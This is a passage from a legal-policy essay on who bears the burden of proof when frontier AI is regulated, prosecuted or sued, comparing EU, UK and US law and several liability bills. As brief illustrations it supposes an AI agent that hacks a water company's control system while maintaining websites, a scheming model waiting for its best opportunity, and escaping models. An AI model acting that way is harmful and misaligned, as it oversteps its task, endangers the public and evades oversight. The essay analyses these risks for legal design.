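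The burden moves back to the Commission when it wants to impose a fine. Under Article 101, which was due to apply from August 2026, the Commission must find that the developer broke the rules intentionally or negligently. In competition cases, European courts have long required the Commission to prove the infringement and given companies the benefit of the doubt, and they will probably do the same in AI cases. The courts can also cancel, reduce or increase a fine, so they have more control over it than an American judge would have over an order under the FRONTIER Act.

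The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $50 billion, that is $1.5 billion. A rule that raised the company's chance of losing from 30% to 60% would increase its expected fine by as much as $450 million. With fines this large, the burden of proof could affect how a developer behaves.

The Commission can impose the same fines on a developer that supplies misleading information, refuses access to a model, or ignores a request to restrict or withdraw one. It can therefore punish a developer for withholding evidence without proving anything about the model's safety. This answers part of the argument from unequal information, because the developer holds the facts and can be fined for hiding them, even though it doesn't have to prove that the model is safe.

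### A British offence that reverses the burden

Legislators who want a reverse burden in criminal law could follow Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, which makes it an offence for a business to fail to protect people so far as is reasonably practicable. Under section 40, the accused has to prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more, so the court convicts if it cannot tell whether an extra precaution was worth its cost.

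In *R v Davies* (2002), the owner of a plant hire business appealed against his conviction over a man's death at his premises. He argued that section 40 violated the presumption of innocence in the European Convention on Human Rights. The Court of Appeal upheld the section, reasoning that Davies had chosen to run a business in a regulated field and that the prosecution first had to prove that he owed a duty and that safety had fallen short. He was then best placed to explain what he could have done and why he had not done it. He had to prove his defence only on the balance of probabilities, and he faced a fine, not prison.

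Most of this fits a frontier developer well. It has chosen a dangerous business, and it knows which safeguards it considered and what they would have cost. The comparison is weaker on what the prosecution must prove first. In *R v Chargot* (2008), which followed the death of a man driving a dumper truck, the House of Lords held that prosecutors needed to prove only that the work had exposed him to a risk of injury. His death was strong evidence of that. Before an AI catastrophe there is no such evidence, and the two sides dispute whether the model exposes anyone to a material risk.

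A court would also have to decide which measures were practicable. Inspectors know what guard a machine needs, but AI developers and their critics disagree about which measures work, such as whether monitoring a model's reasoning will still work on the next model. A developer that had to prove that nothing more was practicable could lose, even if it had tried hard, because the science was unsettled.

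### What the presumption of innocence allows

British courts look at the substance of a reverse burden, and a long possible sentence makes one much harder to defend. In *Sheldrake*, the drunk driver who had to persuade the court faced at most a few months in prison. The man accused of belonging to a banned organisation faced up to ten years, which was one reason the Lords gave him only an evidential burden. Some risk of prison does not rule out a reverse burden, however. Since 2008 Parliament has allowed prison sentences of up to two years for many health and safety offences, and the reverse burden in section 40 is still in force.

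The American rule depends more on how the statute defines the offence. A state must prove every element of the offence beyond reasonable doubt, but it may require the accused to prove a separate defence. New York defined murder as an intentional killing and let the accused reduce it to manslaughter by proving that he had acted under extreme emotional disturbance. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld this by five votes to three in *Patterson v. New York* (1977). Two years earlier, in *Mullaney v. Wilbur*, the Court had struck down a Maine law that presumed malice, part of the state's definition of murder, unless the accused showed that he had acted in the heat of passion.

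A legislature could therefore change who bears the burden by moving the precautions requirement from the offence to a defence. If the offence is "releasing a frontier model without taking every reasonably practicable precaution", the prosecution has to prove that a precaution was missing. If it is "releasing a frontier model that creates a material risk of catastrophe", with a defence for developers that took every such precaution, the accused can be required to prove the defence. The Court warned in *Patterson* that the Constitution limits this kind of redrafting, but it did not say what the limits are.

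American law also offers a lighter burden for executives. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the president of a supermarket chain had been convicted over rats in a food warehouse. The Supreme Court held that an executive with the authority to prevent a violation could be guilty without having taken part in it. But if he produced evidence that he had been powerless to prevent it, the government had to disprove that beyond reasonable doubt. A similar AI statute would hold senior managers responsible while giving them only an evidential burden.

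### Whether an AI offence would pass

A law could make it an offence to create a material risk of catastrophe, require the defendant to prove that it took precautions, and punish companies only with fines. Such a law would probably survive a legal challenge in both countries, but it would be nearly useless before a disaster because prosecutors would have to prove the risk beyond reasonable doubt. In *Addington*, Chief Justice Burger doubted whether a state could prove to that standard that a person is dangerous, and his doubts apply at least as strongly to a model.

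A legislature could drop that element and make it a crime to release any model above a certain size unless the accused proved it safe. This offence would be easy to prosecute but much more vulnerable to legal challenge. People whose models were harmless would be convicted if they could not prove it, and it may be that nobody could prove it for the most capable models. If the offence carried a long prison sentence, British judges would probably reduce the defence to an evidential burden. In the United States, the wording might satisfy *Patterson*, but the Court said there were constitutional limits without specifying them, and this is the sort of statute they are meant to catch.

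The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, takes a more conventional approach. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that people who recklessly broke certain provisions could get up to 20 years in prison. Recklessness would be an element of the offence, so the prosecution would have to prove it beyond reasonable doubt. Courts should accept that arrangement, but it would be difficult to convict a researcher who sincerely believed that her system fell outside the ban and had respectable colleagues who agreed.

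Criminal law is easier to use when it enforces a decision that somebody else has already made. If developers need a licence, prosecutors only have to prove the release, at least under the English rule on licences described earlier. Under the FRONTIER Act, anyone who wilfully violated an emergency order could get up to ten years in prison. Prosecutors would have to prove the order and the wilful violation, but not that the model was dangerous. The threat of prison may matter more than the bill's civil penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day, since a company that earns $100 million a day could pay that for a long time.

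An executive could therefore go to prison for disobeying an order that the Secretary had issued on no more than a reasonable belief. The Supreme Court accepted a similar arrangement for wartime price controls in *Yakus v. United States* (1944), where the accused could not challenge the controls at their trial but could have done so earlier in a special court. That reasoning would cover a final order under the bill, which a developer can challenge in court in Washington. It does not fit a provisional order well, because the Secretary could let one lapse after 45 days without issuing a final order. No court could then decide whether the evidence had been adequate, except on a constitutional claim, but the person who disobeyed the order could still be prosecuted.

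## Placing the burden in civil suits

Someone who blames a model for an injury can sue its developer for damages. The claimant must prove the case, so inconclusive evidence favours the developer, as it usually does in enforcement. A suit normally comes after the harm, but the prospect of damages can still help prevent a catastrophe if developers expect to pay for one. That expectation depends partly on how hard it is for a claimant to win.

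### What a claimant has to prove

The ordinary claim for a careless injury is negligence. In Britain and the United States, the claimant must show that four things are more likely than not:

1. Duty: the developer had a legal duty to take care to avoid harming people like the claimant.
2. Breach: the developer did not take reasonable care.
3. Causation: that failure caused the injury.
4. Loss: the injury is of a kind that the law compensates.

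In a product liability claim, the claimant usually has to prove a defect instead of a breach. A claimant who has been in hospital can prove loss fairly easily. Developers may dispute that they owed a duty when a criminal misused the model, because courts are reluctant to hold one person liable for another's crime. But breach and causation are likely to be the hardest to prove.

American judges often explain breach with a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour. A defendant is careless if it skipped a precaution whose cost, B, was less than the probability of an accident, P, multiplied by the loss, L:

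B < P × L

Nobody has a good estimate of P, the probability of harm, for a frontier model. A developer can't prove with present methods that the yearly risk of catastrophe is below 1 in 10,000, and a claimant, who has seen much less of the evidence, can't prove that it is higher. This uncertainty would keep a model off the market under a strict licensing law, but it protects the developer in a negligence suit.

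The claimant also has to identify which decision was careless. *New legal framework determines who's to blame for a rogue AI*, in The Brighter Side of News, reports that Martin Hilbert, a communication professor, lists five places to look: the goal the developer set, the training, the deployment, the user's instructions and the monitoring afterwards. A different company may control each one, and most of the records are private.

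Causation is particularly hard to prove when someone misuses a model. Suppose that of every 1,000 terrorist groups that try to make a certain pathogen, 10 would succeed without AI and 18 would succeed with a model's help. The model has raised the risk by 80%. But 10 of the 18 successes would have happened anyway, so the chance that the model made the difference in any one attack is 8/18, or about 44%. Without more specific evidence, the victims would lose. In general, if a model makes success r times as likely, the chance that it made the difference is (r − 1)/r, which is above 50% only if the model more than doubles the risk.

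Making the developer disprove causation would not help the victims here, because the developer could point to the other 56%. Shifting the burden would help them if nobody knew the figures, which is much closer to reality.

American courts have occasionally reversed the burden of proving causation. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired towards a companion, and a pellet hit him in the eye. He couldn't tell whose gun it came from. The California Supreme Court made each hunter prove that his own shot had not caused the injury, and since neither could, both were liable. The rule would fit a case in which an attacker got dangerous help from one of two badly guarded models and nobody could tell which. It fits less well if the attacker might have succeeded without a model, because then the cause may be something other than a careless developer.

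### Accidents that suggest carelessness

Sometimes an accident is itself evidence of a breach. In *Byrne v. Boadle* (1863), a barrel of flour fell from the window of a Liverpool warehouse onto a man in the street, who could not say how it had happened. The court held that barrels do not normally fall out of windows unless somebody has been careless, and that the warehouse owner had to give evidence to the contrary. Lawyers call this rule *res ipsa loquitur*, "the thing speaks for itself". It generally requires an accident of a kind that does not normally happen without negligence, and a defendant who controlled whatever caused it.

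In English courts and most American ones, the rule lets the court infer carelessness without shifting the persuasive burden to the developer. The developer would be under pressure to explain the accident, but would win if its explanation left the court undecided. A minority of American states go further and presume negligence.

Both conditions are hard to meet in AI cases. Nobody knows how often models cause accidents when their developers have been careful, so a court can't easily infer carelessness from an accident. Users also control part of what a model does. The rule fits better when a model does harm during its developer's own tests, as in the attack on Hugging Face, because the developer chose the task and built the sandbox.

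The *AI LEAD Act*, a bill that Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in the U.S. Senate in September 2025, uses a similar rule for defects. A court may infer that a defect caused the harm, without proof of any specific defect, if the incident was of a kind that ordinarily results from a defect and did not come solely from other causes. The court doesn't have to draw this inference, so the claimant still bears the persuasive burden.

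### Liability without carelessness

People who blast rock with explosives are usually liable for the damage they cause, however careful they were. This rule, called strict liability for an abnormally dangerous activity, removes the question of breach rather than shifting the burden of proof on it to the defendant. The claimant still has to prove causation and loss.

Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, an activity is abnormally dangerous if it is not in common use and creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care. In *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990), a federal appeals court refused to hold the shipper of a toxic chemical strictly liable for a leak from a railway car, because ordinary care would have been enough to prevent it. A frontier developer that relied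 on this case would have to argue that ordinary care is enough to make its models safe, which would be awkward if it had publicly warned of catastrophe.

The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) proposes a model bill that would make developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm caused by models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The bill defines catastrophic harm as at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion of property damage or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. Claimants could reach these figures by adding up harm from smaller incidents over any 12 months. Developers could not defend themselves by arguing that a model acted on its own.

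Under the bill, claimants would not have to show a careless decision or a defect, but they would still have to prove causation, so the victims in the pathogen example would lose under strict liability too. Because of the threshold, the families of 99 victims would have to rely on ordinary law, but one more death would make the developer strictly liable to all the families.

A companion bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) would instead designate frontier models as products and their developers as manufacturers. American courts have already begun to consider product liability claims against AI developers. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* notes that in *Garcia v. Character.AI*, a court let such a claim against a chatbot's developer proceed. Stone's *How Will Courts Address Potential Liability Against AI Companies?* (2026) describes *St. Clair v. X.AI*, a suit over sexually explicit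 deepfakes in which the claimant pleads both strict liability and negligence.

Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, would impose strict liability on developers of AI that combines high autonomy, broad generality and superior intelligence, with safe harbours for more limited and controllable systems. A powerful model would in effect count as abnormally dangerous unless its developer showed otherwise in a safety case. The developer would bear the burden of persuasion, much as it would under a licence, but if it failed, it could still release the model and would be strictly liable for the harm it caused.

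A jury reading that safety case after a thousand deaths may struggle to believe it ever looked convincing. A ruling before release would avoid this hindsight bias, but it would require a body much like a licensing authority.

### The European directive, step by step

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 on liability for defective products* (2024) expressly treats software as a product and gives claimants more help proving defect and causation. Suppose a developer releases an AI agent in 2027, and a small business uses it to maintain websites. While trying to finish a job, the agent breaks into a water company's control system and changes the chemical dosing. Marta drinks the water at home, becomes seriously ill and sues the developer.

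1. Article 10(1) gives Marta the burden of proving the defect, the damage and the causal link between them.
2. Under Article 9, she must first present enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible, such as hospital records and the water company's logs. The court must then order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, as far as this is necessary and proportionate. It can protect trade secrets, and can make the developer present the material in a form that is easy to understand.
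3. If the developer doesn't disclose the evidence, Article 10(2) presumes that the agent was defective. The same presumption applies if Marta shows that the agent broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or that an obvious malfunction in foreseeable use caused the damage. Breaking into a waterworks while updating a website looks like an obvious malfunction.
4. Once Marta has established a defect, Article 10(3) presumes causation if her illness is of a kind typically consistent with it.
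5. If she still faces excessive difficulties because of technical or scientific complexity, Article 10(4) presumes the defect, the causal link or both, provided she shows that whatever the court is to presume is likely.
6. The developer may rebut any of these presumptions under Article 10(5). It might prove, for example, that an employee of the water company had changed the dosing by mistake.

Disclosure by itself shifts neither burden, because a developer that hands over everything may still win. It also reveals little if the developer never ran the important tests. In that case, Marta would need the presumptions.

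The directive does not specify how thoroughly a developer must rebut a presumption. Section 292 of Germany's Code of Civil Procedure generally requires the other side to prove the opposite of what a statute presumes, so the persuasive burden shifts to the developer. Courts in other countries could require less. The word "likely" in Article 10(4) may also matter more in some countries than in others. German judges normally have to be convinced that a fact is true, so accepting proof that it is likely clearly lowers the standard. Irish courts already decide civil cases on the balance of probabilities, so "likely" would lower the standard there only if courts read it as something weaker.

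European judges had already made defects easier to prove before these rules. Mondaq's *Defective by design* describes a 2015 ruling on pacemakers and implanted defibrillators, in which the EU's Court of Justice held that if a group of devices had an abnormally high failure rate, a court could treat each one as defective without proof that it was faulty. This reasoning suits AI models well, since every copy of a model has the same weights. In 2017 the same court let national judges infer from serious, specific and consistent evidence that a vaccine was defective and had caused harm, even though there was no scientific consensus.

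Misuse is harder to fit into the scheme. A model that gives a terrorist accurate instructions for making a pathogen has not obviously malfunctioned. The victims would have to show that the model fell short of the safety people are entitled to expect, or rely on one of the other presumptions.

The developer has a defence if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. The poor state of AI testing could make this easier to prove. But the developer must prove it for the whole period in which it controls the product, so a developer that can still update its model would have to show that the defect remained undiscoverable after release. A member state can also remove the defence for specific categories of product if it has a proportionate public-interest reason, and frontier models would be an obvious candidate.

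### Who can use the directive

EU member states had until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. As corrected in May 2026, it covers products that reach the market after 8 December. Earlier products stay under the 1985 directive, which has no comparable presumptions or disclosure rules.

National law matters because a directive binds governments. The Court of Justice held in *Faccini Dori* (1994) that a person cannot enforce an unimplemented directive directly against a private party. If Marta's country missed the deadline, her court would have to interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as possible. If that interpretation did not help her enough, she might have a claim against the state.

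Only natural persons can claim under the directive. It covers death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property not used exclusively for work, and loss of data not used for professional purposes. Marta could claim for her illness, but the directive would not allow the water company to recover the cost of cleaning its pipes, or a restaurant the profits it lost while the water was off. An attack on critical infrastructure might cause billions of euros in such losses. The directive also excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

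However, neither contracts nor national law can cap a developer's liability to the people the directive protects. A court could therefore award a large sum, though the developer may be unable to pay it.

### The directive that Europe dropped

In September 2022, the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive for fault-based claims. EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495* describes it as a set of common rules on disclosure and the burden of proof. It would have helped companies as well as individuals.

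The proposal contained two main presumptions. If a defendant disobeyed an order to disclose evidence about a high-risk AI system, the court would presume that the defendant had broken the relevant duty of care. The court would also presume a causal link between the defendant's fault and the AI's output if the claimant showed the fault and proved that the output had led to the damage, and if the fault was reasonably likely to have influenced the output.

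The causal presumption covered only part of the chain of causation. In Marta's case, the court could have presumed that poor testing led the agent to attack the waterworks, but she would still have had to prove that the attack made her ill. For high-risk systems, the presumption did not apply if the defendant showed that the claimant could reasonably get the evidence and expertise needed to prove the link. For other systems, it applied only if the court thought the link would be excessively difficult to prove. The defendant could rebut both presumptions.

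In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement. Material Tech's *Who's liable for AI harms* also reports that the EU dropped it. A water company harmed by an AI agent therefore has to rely on its contracts and on national law, whose rules on proof vary by country.

| Device | Element | Effect on the burden |
|---|---|---|
| *Res ipsa loquitur* | Breach | The court may infer carelessness, but the claimant usually still has to persuade |
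| Strict liability for abnormal danger | Breach | Nobody has to prove it |
| The rule in *Summers v. Tice* | Causation | Each careless defendant must persuade |
| Disclosure under Article 9 | Mainly defect and causation | The developer must hand over evidence |
| Presumptions under Article 10 | Defect and causation | The developer must rebut, in some countries by persuading |
| The withdrawn AI Liability Directive | Breach, and the link from fault to output | The defendant would have had to rebut |

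### American bills that would help claimants

The AI LEAD Act gives claimants four grounds for liability: careless design, inadequate warnings, a broken promise about the product, or a defective condition that made it unreasonably dangerous. Claimants must prove whichever ground they rely on by a preponderance of the evidence. The bill's definition of "harm" includes financial and reputational injury, so it covers some losses that the European Union directive leaves out. But it lets only individuals, classes of individuals and attorneys general sue, so the water company in Marta's case would apparently have no claim under it either.

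For defective design, the claimant generally has to prove that the developer could have reduced the danger with a reasonable alternative design. Proving this could be very expensive if the alternative is a differently trained frontier model, but much cheaper if it is an extra filter. The requirement does not apply if the design was "manifestly unreasonable". The U.S. Senate bill also ties the requirement to the claim for careless design, so a claimant might avoid it by suing over a defective condition instead. The developer is liable for a defective condition even if it "exercised all possible care".

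If a product breaks an applicable safety law, the bill treats it as defective with respect to the risks the law was meant to reduce. This is stronger than a presumption because the developer cannot rebut it. Compliance, by contrast, is only evidence in the developer's favour. A safety statute would therefore help claimants in court even if regulators rarely enforced it.

Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft bill of March 2026 has similar rules. Stone (2026), in *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability*, reports that it would allow negligence, strict liability and warranty claims, and would not require proof of an alternative design when the existing one was manifestly unreasonable.

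On October 7, 2026, Representative Lori Trahan released a discussion draft called the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act, according to Targeted News Service. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that it would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, and Grande (2026), in *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*, describes its aim similarly. That aim doesn't show which burden of proof would change, because a law could make suits easier by removing the need to prove fault, by presuming causation, or just by confirming that people who never dealt with the developer have a right to sue.

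Senators Hawley and Chris Murphy have proposed a narrower bill, the AI Agent Accountability Act. It would make developers liable if they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack and failed to implement reasonable safeguards against hacking, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*. A claimant would presumably have to prove both what the developer knew and what its safeguards lacked, though the developer's own test results would often be enough to prove what it knew.

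More bills are likely because the incoming Democratic majorities are preparing proposals on company liability and testing, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026).

### Proposals that protect developers

Other proposals would give developers protection from suits in return for precautions. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, suggests that developers could choose to be overseen by private bodies that the government authorises. A developer that met such a body's heightened standard of care would get protection from tort suits over its customers' misuse of its models. (Torts are civil wrongs such as negligence.)

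In effect, victims could not sue a developer that had already satisfied a certifier. This could improve safety if certifiers are competent and strict, since they can act before anyone gets hurt. But certifiers that compete for customers have a reason to be lenient, and a victim might have no remedy for a certifier's mistake. Ball includes safeguards against a race to the bottom, and their effectiveness would matter a great deal because misuse is one of the main routes to catastrophe.

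Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act of 2025 is more limited. It would protect developers when a professional such as a doctor or lawyer uses their product to serve a client, if the developer publishes certain technical information and documents the product's limits. NBC News reports that it would not protect developers that acted recklessly or committed wilful misconduct. The bill would therefore leave the professional liable for many ordinary mistakes, but it has little bearing on harm caused by terrorists or escaping models.

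California's SB 813 originally offered much stronger protection. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), the March 2025 version gave civil immunity for harm from AI that a private organisation had certified. The law firm Pillsbury called this an affirmative defence, which would normally leave the developer to prove that it qualified. Fathom, where Ball was a fellow, sponsored the bill, and the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) lists it as the source.

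None of that protection survived in the text that the governor signed in September 2026, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). The signed text sets up a voluntary scheme for designating expert auditors. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit was performed to a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". This clause shifts neither the evidential nor the persuasive burden. Oddly, it mentions only that an audit took place, not that the system did well in it, so a claimant could presumably use a bad audit as evidence too.

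Developers can also try to protect themselves by contract. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) describes one large provider whose terms make business customers "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. Such terms may decide whether the provider or its customer pays, but they do not normally bind a third party like Marta. The AI LEAD Act would make unreasonable limits on liability unenforceable, and the Future of Life Institute bill would void contracts that make others indemnify a frontier developer.

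### Damages that nobody can pay

Suppose a release has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, so the expected harm is $1 billion. The developer has $50 billion and would go bankrupt if it owed more, so that is the most it can pay. If its victims were certain to win in court, it would expect to pay 1/1,000 of $50 billion, or $50 million. If they had a 30% chance of winning, it would expect to pay $15 million. If a burden of proof more favorable to them doubled that chance, it would expect to pay $30 million. This would double the developer's financial incentive to prevent the damage, but its expected payment would still be only 3% of the expected harm.

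Some harms would also be hard to sue over even if the developer could pay. Millions of people might each lose a little, or nobody might be able to trace the damage to one model. If a catastrophe killed everyone, nobody would be left to sue, so a developer that thought only about damages could ignore that outcome.

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the American law professor Gabriel Weil proposes correcting this with punitive damages for smaller accidents. When a developer causes harm it can pay for, but its conduct also risked harm it could not pay for, the court would add damages to reflect the larger risk. In the example, the developer could not pay for $950 million of the expected harm. If the same weakness has a 1 in 10 chance of causing a smaller accident first, a court could award $9.5 billion in punitive damages for that accident,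 because a tenth of $9.5 billion is $950 million. The developer would then have a reason to fix the weakness before release.

American law makes such an award difficult. Many states allow punitive damages only for malice or similar misconduct, and some require clear and convincing evidence of it. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the U.S. Supreme Court indicated that punitive damages of more than nine times the compensation will rarely be constitutional. If the accident caused $10 million of harm, an award of $9.5 billion would be 950 times the compensation. The claimant would also have to prove the 1 in 1,000 risk, which nobody can measure well. A legislature could ask a specialist agency to estimate that risk instead. But the method works only after an accident, and a scheming model that waits for its best opportunity might not cause one.

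Compulsory insurance could mean that a model's safety is judged before release instead of after an accident. An insurer that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to study the model first and to refuse cover if the developer's evidence is unconvincing. The developer would then have to persuade a private company, though only about losses within the policy limit. American reactor owners carry $500 million of private cover for each site and share larger losses, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. In return for a cap on their liability, they give up several defences in a major accident, including that they were not at fault. A fund of that size would cover less than 2% of a $1 trillion catastrophe.

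Some proposals provide for someone else to pay when a developer cannot. Under the AI LEAD Act, a business that deploys a model can be liable in place of an insolvent developer. This would encourage businesses to choose reliable suppliers, but most of these businesses could not pay after a catastrophe either. The Future of Life Institute would exempt them. The European Union directive allows, but does not require, member states to set up compensation schemes for victims of insolvent companies, preferably without public money.

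An injunction, a court order to stop doing something, could in principle prevent the harm altogether, but the claimant normally has to justify it. In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), a case about naval sonar and whales, the U.S. Supreme Court held that a claimant seeking a preliminary injunction must show that irreparable harm is likely, not just possible. A claimant who proved beyond any doubt that a model had a 1 in 100 chance of causing a catastrophe this year would probably fail that test, even though that risk is a hundred times the limit of 1 in 10,000.

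The AI LEAD Act allows injunctions too, but it makes a developer liable only once its product has harmed the claimant, so an injunction would seem to come too late to prevent the first disaster. MeriTalk reports that the AI Agent Accountability Act would let the federal and state attorneys general sue to block developers that commit or attempt a hacking offence. They could then act on a failed attack, though they would still have to prove the attempt. To let courts act earlier, a legislature could allow an injunction whenever a developer lacks a required safeguard, without requiring proof that a catastrophe was likely.

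## Combining the burdens into a workable rule

A developer may need a licence, answer to an enforcement agency afterwards, and still face suits from anyone its model injures. What it has to prove at one stage can affect the others, so a drafter who sets each burden separately may be surprised by the result, most of all if a licence turns out to make the developer immune from suits.

### When approval blocks a lawsuit

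In 1996 a balloon catheter burst inside Charles Riegel's coronary artery. His doctor had inflated it to 10 atmospheres, although the label set a limit of 8 and advised against using it in arteries like his. Riegel needed emergency bypass surgery, and he and his wife sued the manufacturer, Medtronic, over the catheter's design and labelling, among other things. The FDA had already granted the catheter premarket approval, its strictest review for medical devices, which requires "reasonable assurance" that a device is safe and effective. Federal law bars states from imposing device safety requirements that differ from or add to the federal ones.

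In *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc.* (2008), eight of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices held that this statute barred the suit, because a jury verdict that Medtronic should have made a safer catheter would amount to an additional state requirement. Justice Scalia argued that juries see the people a design has hurt but not the patients it has helped. Justice Ginsburg, dissenting, doubted that Congress had meant to leave people injured by approved devices with no remedy. She quoted a former FDA chief counsel who had said that even the most thorough review can miss a danger.

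Despite this protection, a claimant can still sue a company for breaking the FDA's rules, because that claim imposes no requirements beyond federal law. The protection also depends on how much the agency examined. The FDA spent an average of 1,200 hours on each application for premarket approval. Most devices reached the market by a quicker route, which required the manufacturer to show only that its device was equivalent to an older one. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court allowed suits over a device that had taken this route.

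By contrast, FDA approval of a drug's label did not protect the manufacturer from liability in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009). Diana Levine, a professional musician, lost her forearm in 2000 after a physician assistant injected an anti-nausea drug straight into her vein and some of it reached an artery. The approved label warned of gangrene but not specifically of the danger of injecting the drug this way. A Vermont jury assessed her damages at $7.4 million. The manufacturer argued that the FDA's approval was a complete defence. It lost six to three because it could have strengthened the warning without waiting for the FDA and had no "clear evidence" that the agency would have rejected the change.

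The two results differ mainly because Congress expressly barred state requirements for medical devices but not for prescription drugs. The 1962 law that made drug companies prove safety to the FDA also preserved state law except where it directly conflicted with the federal statute. A legislature can therefore make developers persuade a regulator that a model is safe and still let victims sue.

National Law Review's *SCOTUS* (2026) explains that in June 2026 the US Supreme Court held 7–2 that federal pesticide law bars claims that Monsanto should have put a cancer warning on its weedkiller Roundup, at least where the Environmental Protection Agency has evaluated the risk itself. The agency had concluded that Roundup's active ingredient was unlikely to cause cancer. Roll Call's *Supreme Court sides with Monsanto over cancer warning* (2026) reports that the ruling blocked thousands of suits.

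An AI statute that overrides state "requirements" could therefore end victims' claims even if its drafters were thinking only of state regulators. Justice Stevens thought roughly this had happened with medical devices, though he agreed that the statute's wording covered lawsuits. The drafters of an AI law should say whether a licence is a complete defence, evidence of reasonable care, or irrelevant. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, OpenAI's blueprint rejects blanket safe harbours but leaves open whether compliance would protect a developer or only count as evidence in its favour.

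A complete defence is easier to justify if the regulator had to be nearly certain before approving the model. It should also cover only risks that the regulator examined with all the relevant facts. American drug law has moved in this direction. In *Merck v. Albrecht* (2019), the Supreme Court said that a drug company relying on the "clear evidence" defence must show that it had fully informed the FDA of the reasons for the warning and that the FDA had said it would not approve that warning. A similar condition for AI would give developers a reason to disclose bad results. Congress should write it into the statute, because in *Buckman v. Plaintiffs' Legal Committee* (2001) the Court barred state-law claims that a company had deceived the FDA.

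### Evidence filed now and used later

A developer that tells a regulator about a weakness also supplies evidence to future claimants and prosecutors. American companies, unlike individuals, cannot withhold documents to avoid incriminating themselves.

This can discourage testing. Suppose an optional test has a 1 in 10 chance of finding a serious flaw, and a written record of the flaw would add $50 million to the damages the developer expects to pay. Running the test then adds $5 million to the developer's expected costs, minus whatever it would save by fixing the flaw. Many developers would still run the test, but some might ask to hear the results by phone to avoid creating a written record.

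American law protects some evidence for this reason. Under Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a claimant cannot use repairs a company made after an accident to prove that the company had been careless. Congress also keeps the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports out of damages suits, though courts can still admit the Board's factual records. An AI statute could similarly prevent claimants from using a prompt voluntary report as proof of carelessness, while letting them prove the flaw with other evidence. This protection should not apply if the developer reported a flaw and then did nothing about it.

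Lawsuits can also encourage disclosure. In Levine's case, the U.S. Supreme Court observed that they uncover unknown hazards and give drug companies a reason to reveal risks promptly. A company that expects a claimant to find a problem may prefer to report it first. Nobody knows which effect would be stronger for AI developers, but it probably depends on how likely they think an outsider is to find the flaw.

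Missing evidence can also matter later, in court. American federal judges can tell a jury to presume that lost electronic records were unfavourable to the party that lost them, but only if that party meant to keep them from the other side. The European Union's Product Liability Directive presumes a defect when a developer disobeys an order to disclose evidence. Neither rule helps much when the developer never ran a test. A licensing or reporting law must first require the developer to run particular tests and keep the results. A court could then presume from a missing result that the model would have failed. This would help a claimant to prove a breach or a defect, but not causation, since a missing test result is little evidence of where an attacker got his instructions.

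### A hundred models under three rules

Suppose reviewers assess 100 models against the yearly limit of 1 in 10,000. They are 99% confident about each of 50 models that it meets the limit, 70% confident about each of another 40, and 20% confident about each of the last 10. If their confidence is well founded, the expected number of models that exceed the limit is 0.5 + 12 + 8, or 20.5.

| Rule | Models that pass | Expected breaches among them | Compliant models refused |
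|---|---|---|---|
| Developer must persuade at 95% | 50 | 0.5 | About 30 |
| Either side must persuade on the balance of probabilities | 90 | 12.5 | 2 |
| Regulator must prove a breach at 90% | 100 | 20.5 | 0 |

The middle row is the same whichever side has to persuade, because on the balance of probabilities, who has the burden matters only if the reviewer is exactly undecided, as in the earlier 50% example, or has no evidence to go on. A duty to file evidence would prevent most cases where there is no evidence. So making developers prove safety, but only on the balance of probabilities, may add little to a properly enforced duty to file evidence.

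The standard of proof matters much more than who bears the burden. If the regulator could stop any model it thought had more than a 5% chance of being in breach, the same 50 models would pass as when the developer must show with 95% confidence that its model complies. A bill that puts the burden of proof on the government can therefore be as strict as one that puts it on developers, if the government has to prove very little. The "adequate evidence" standard in the FRONTIER Act might briefly work this way.

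How strict the rule should be depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Compared with the middle rule, requiring developers to persuade at 95% prevents 12 breaches but leads to the refusal of another 28 compliant models. This is worthwhile if a wrongful release is more than about 2.3 times as bad as a wrongful refusal. Requiring the regulator to prove a breach at 90% avoids 2 refusals of compliant models but lets through 8 more breaches. This makes sense only if a wrongful refusal is more than four times as bad as a wrongful release, which would be hard to defend for catastrophic risk.

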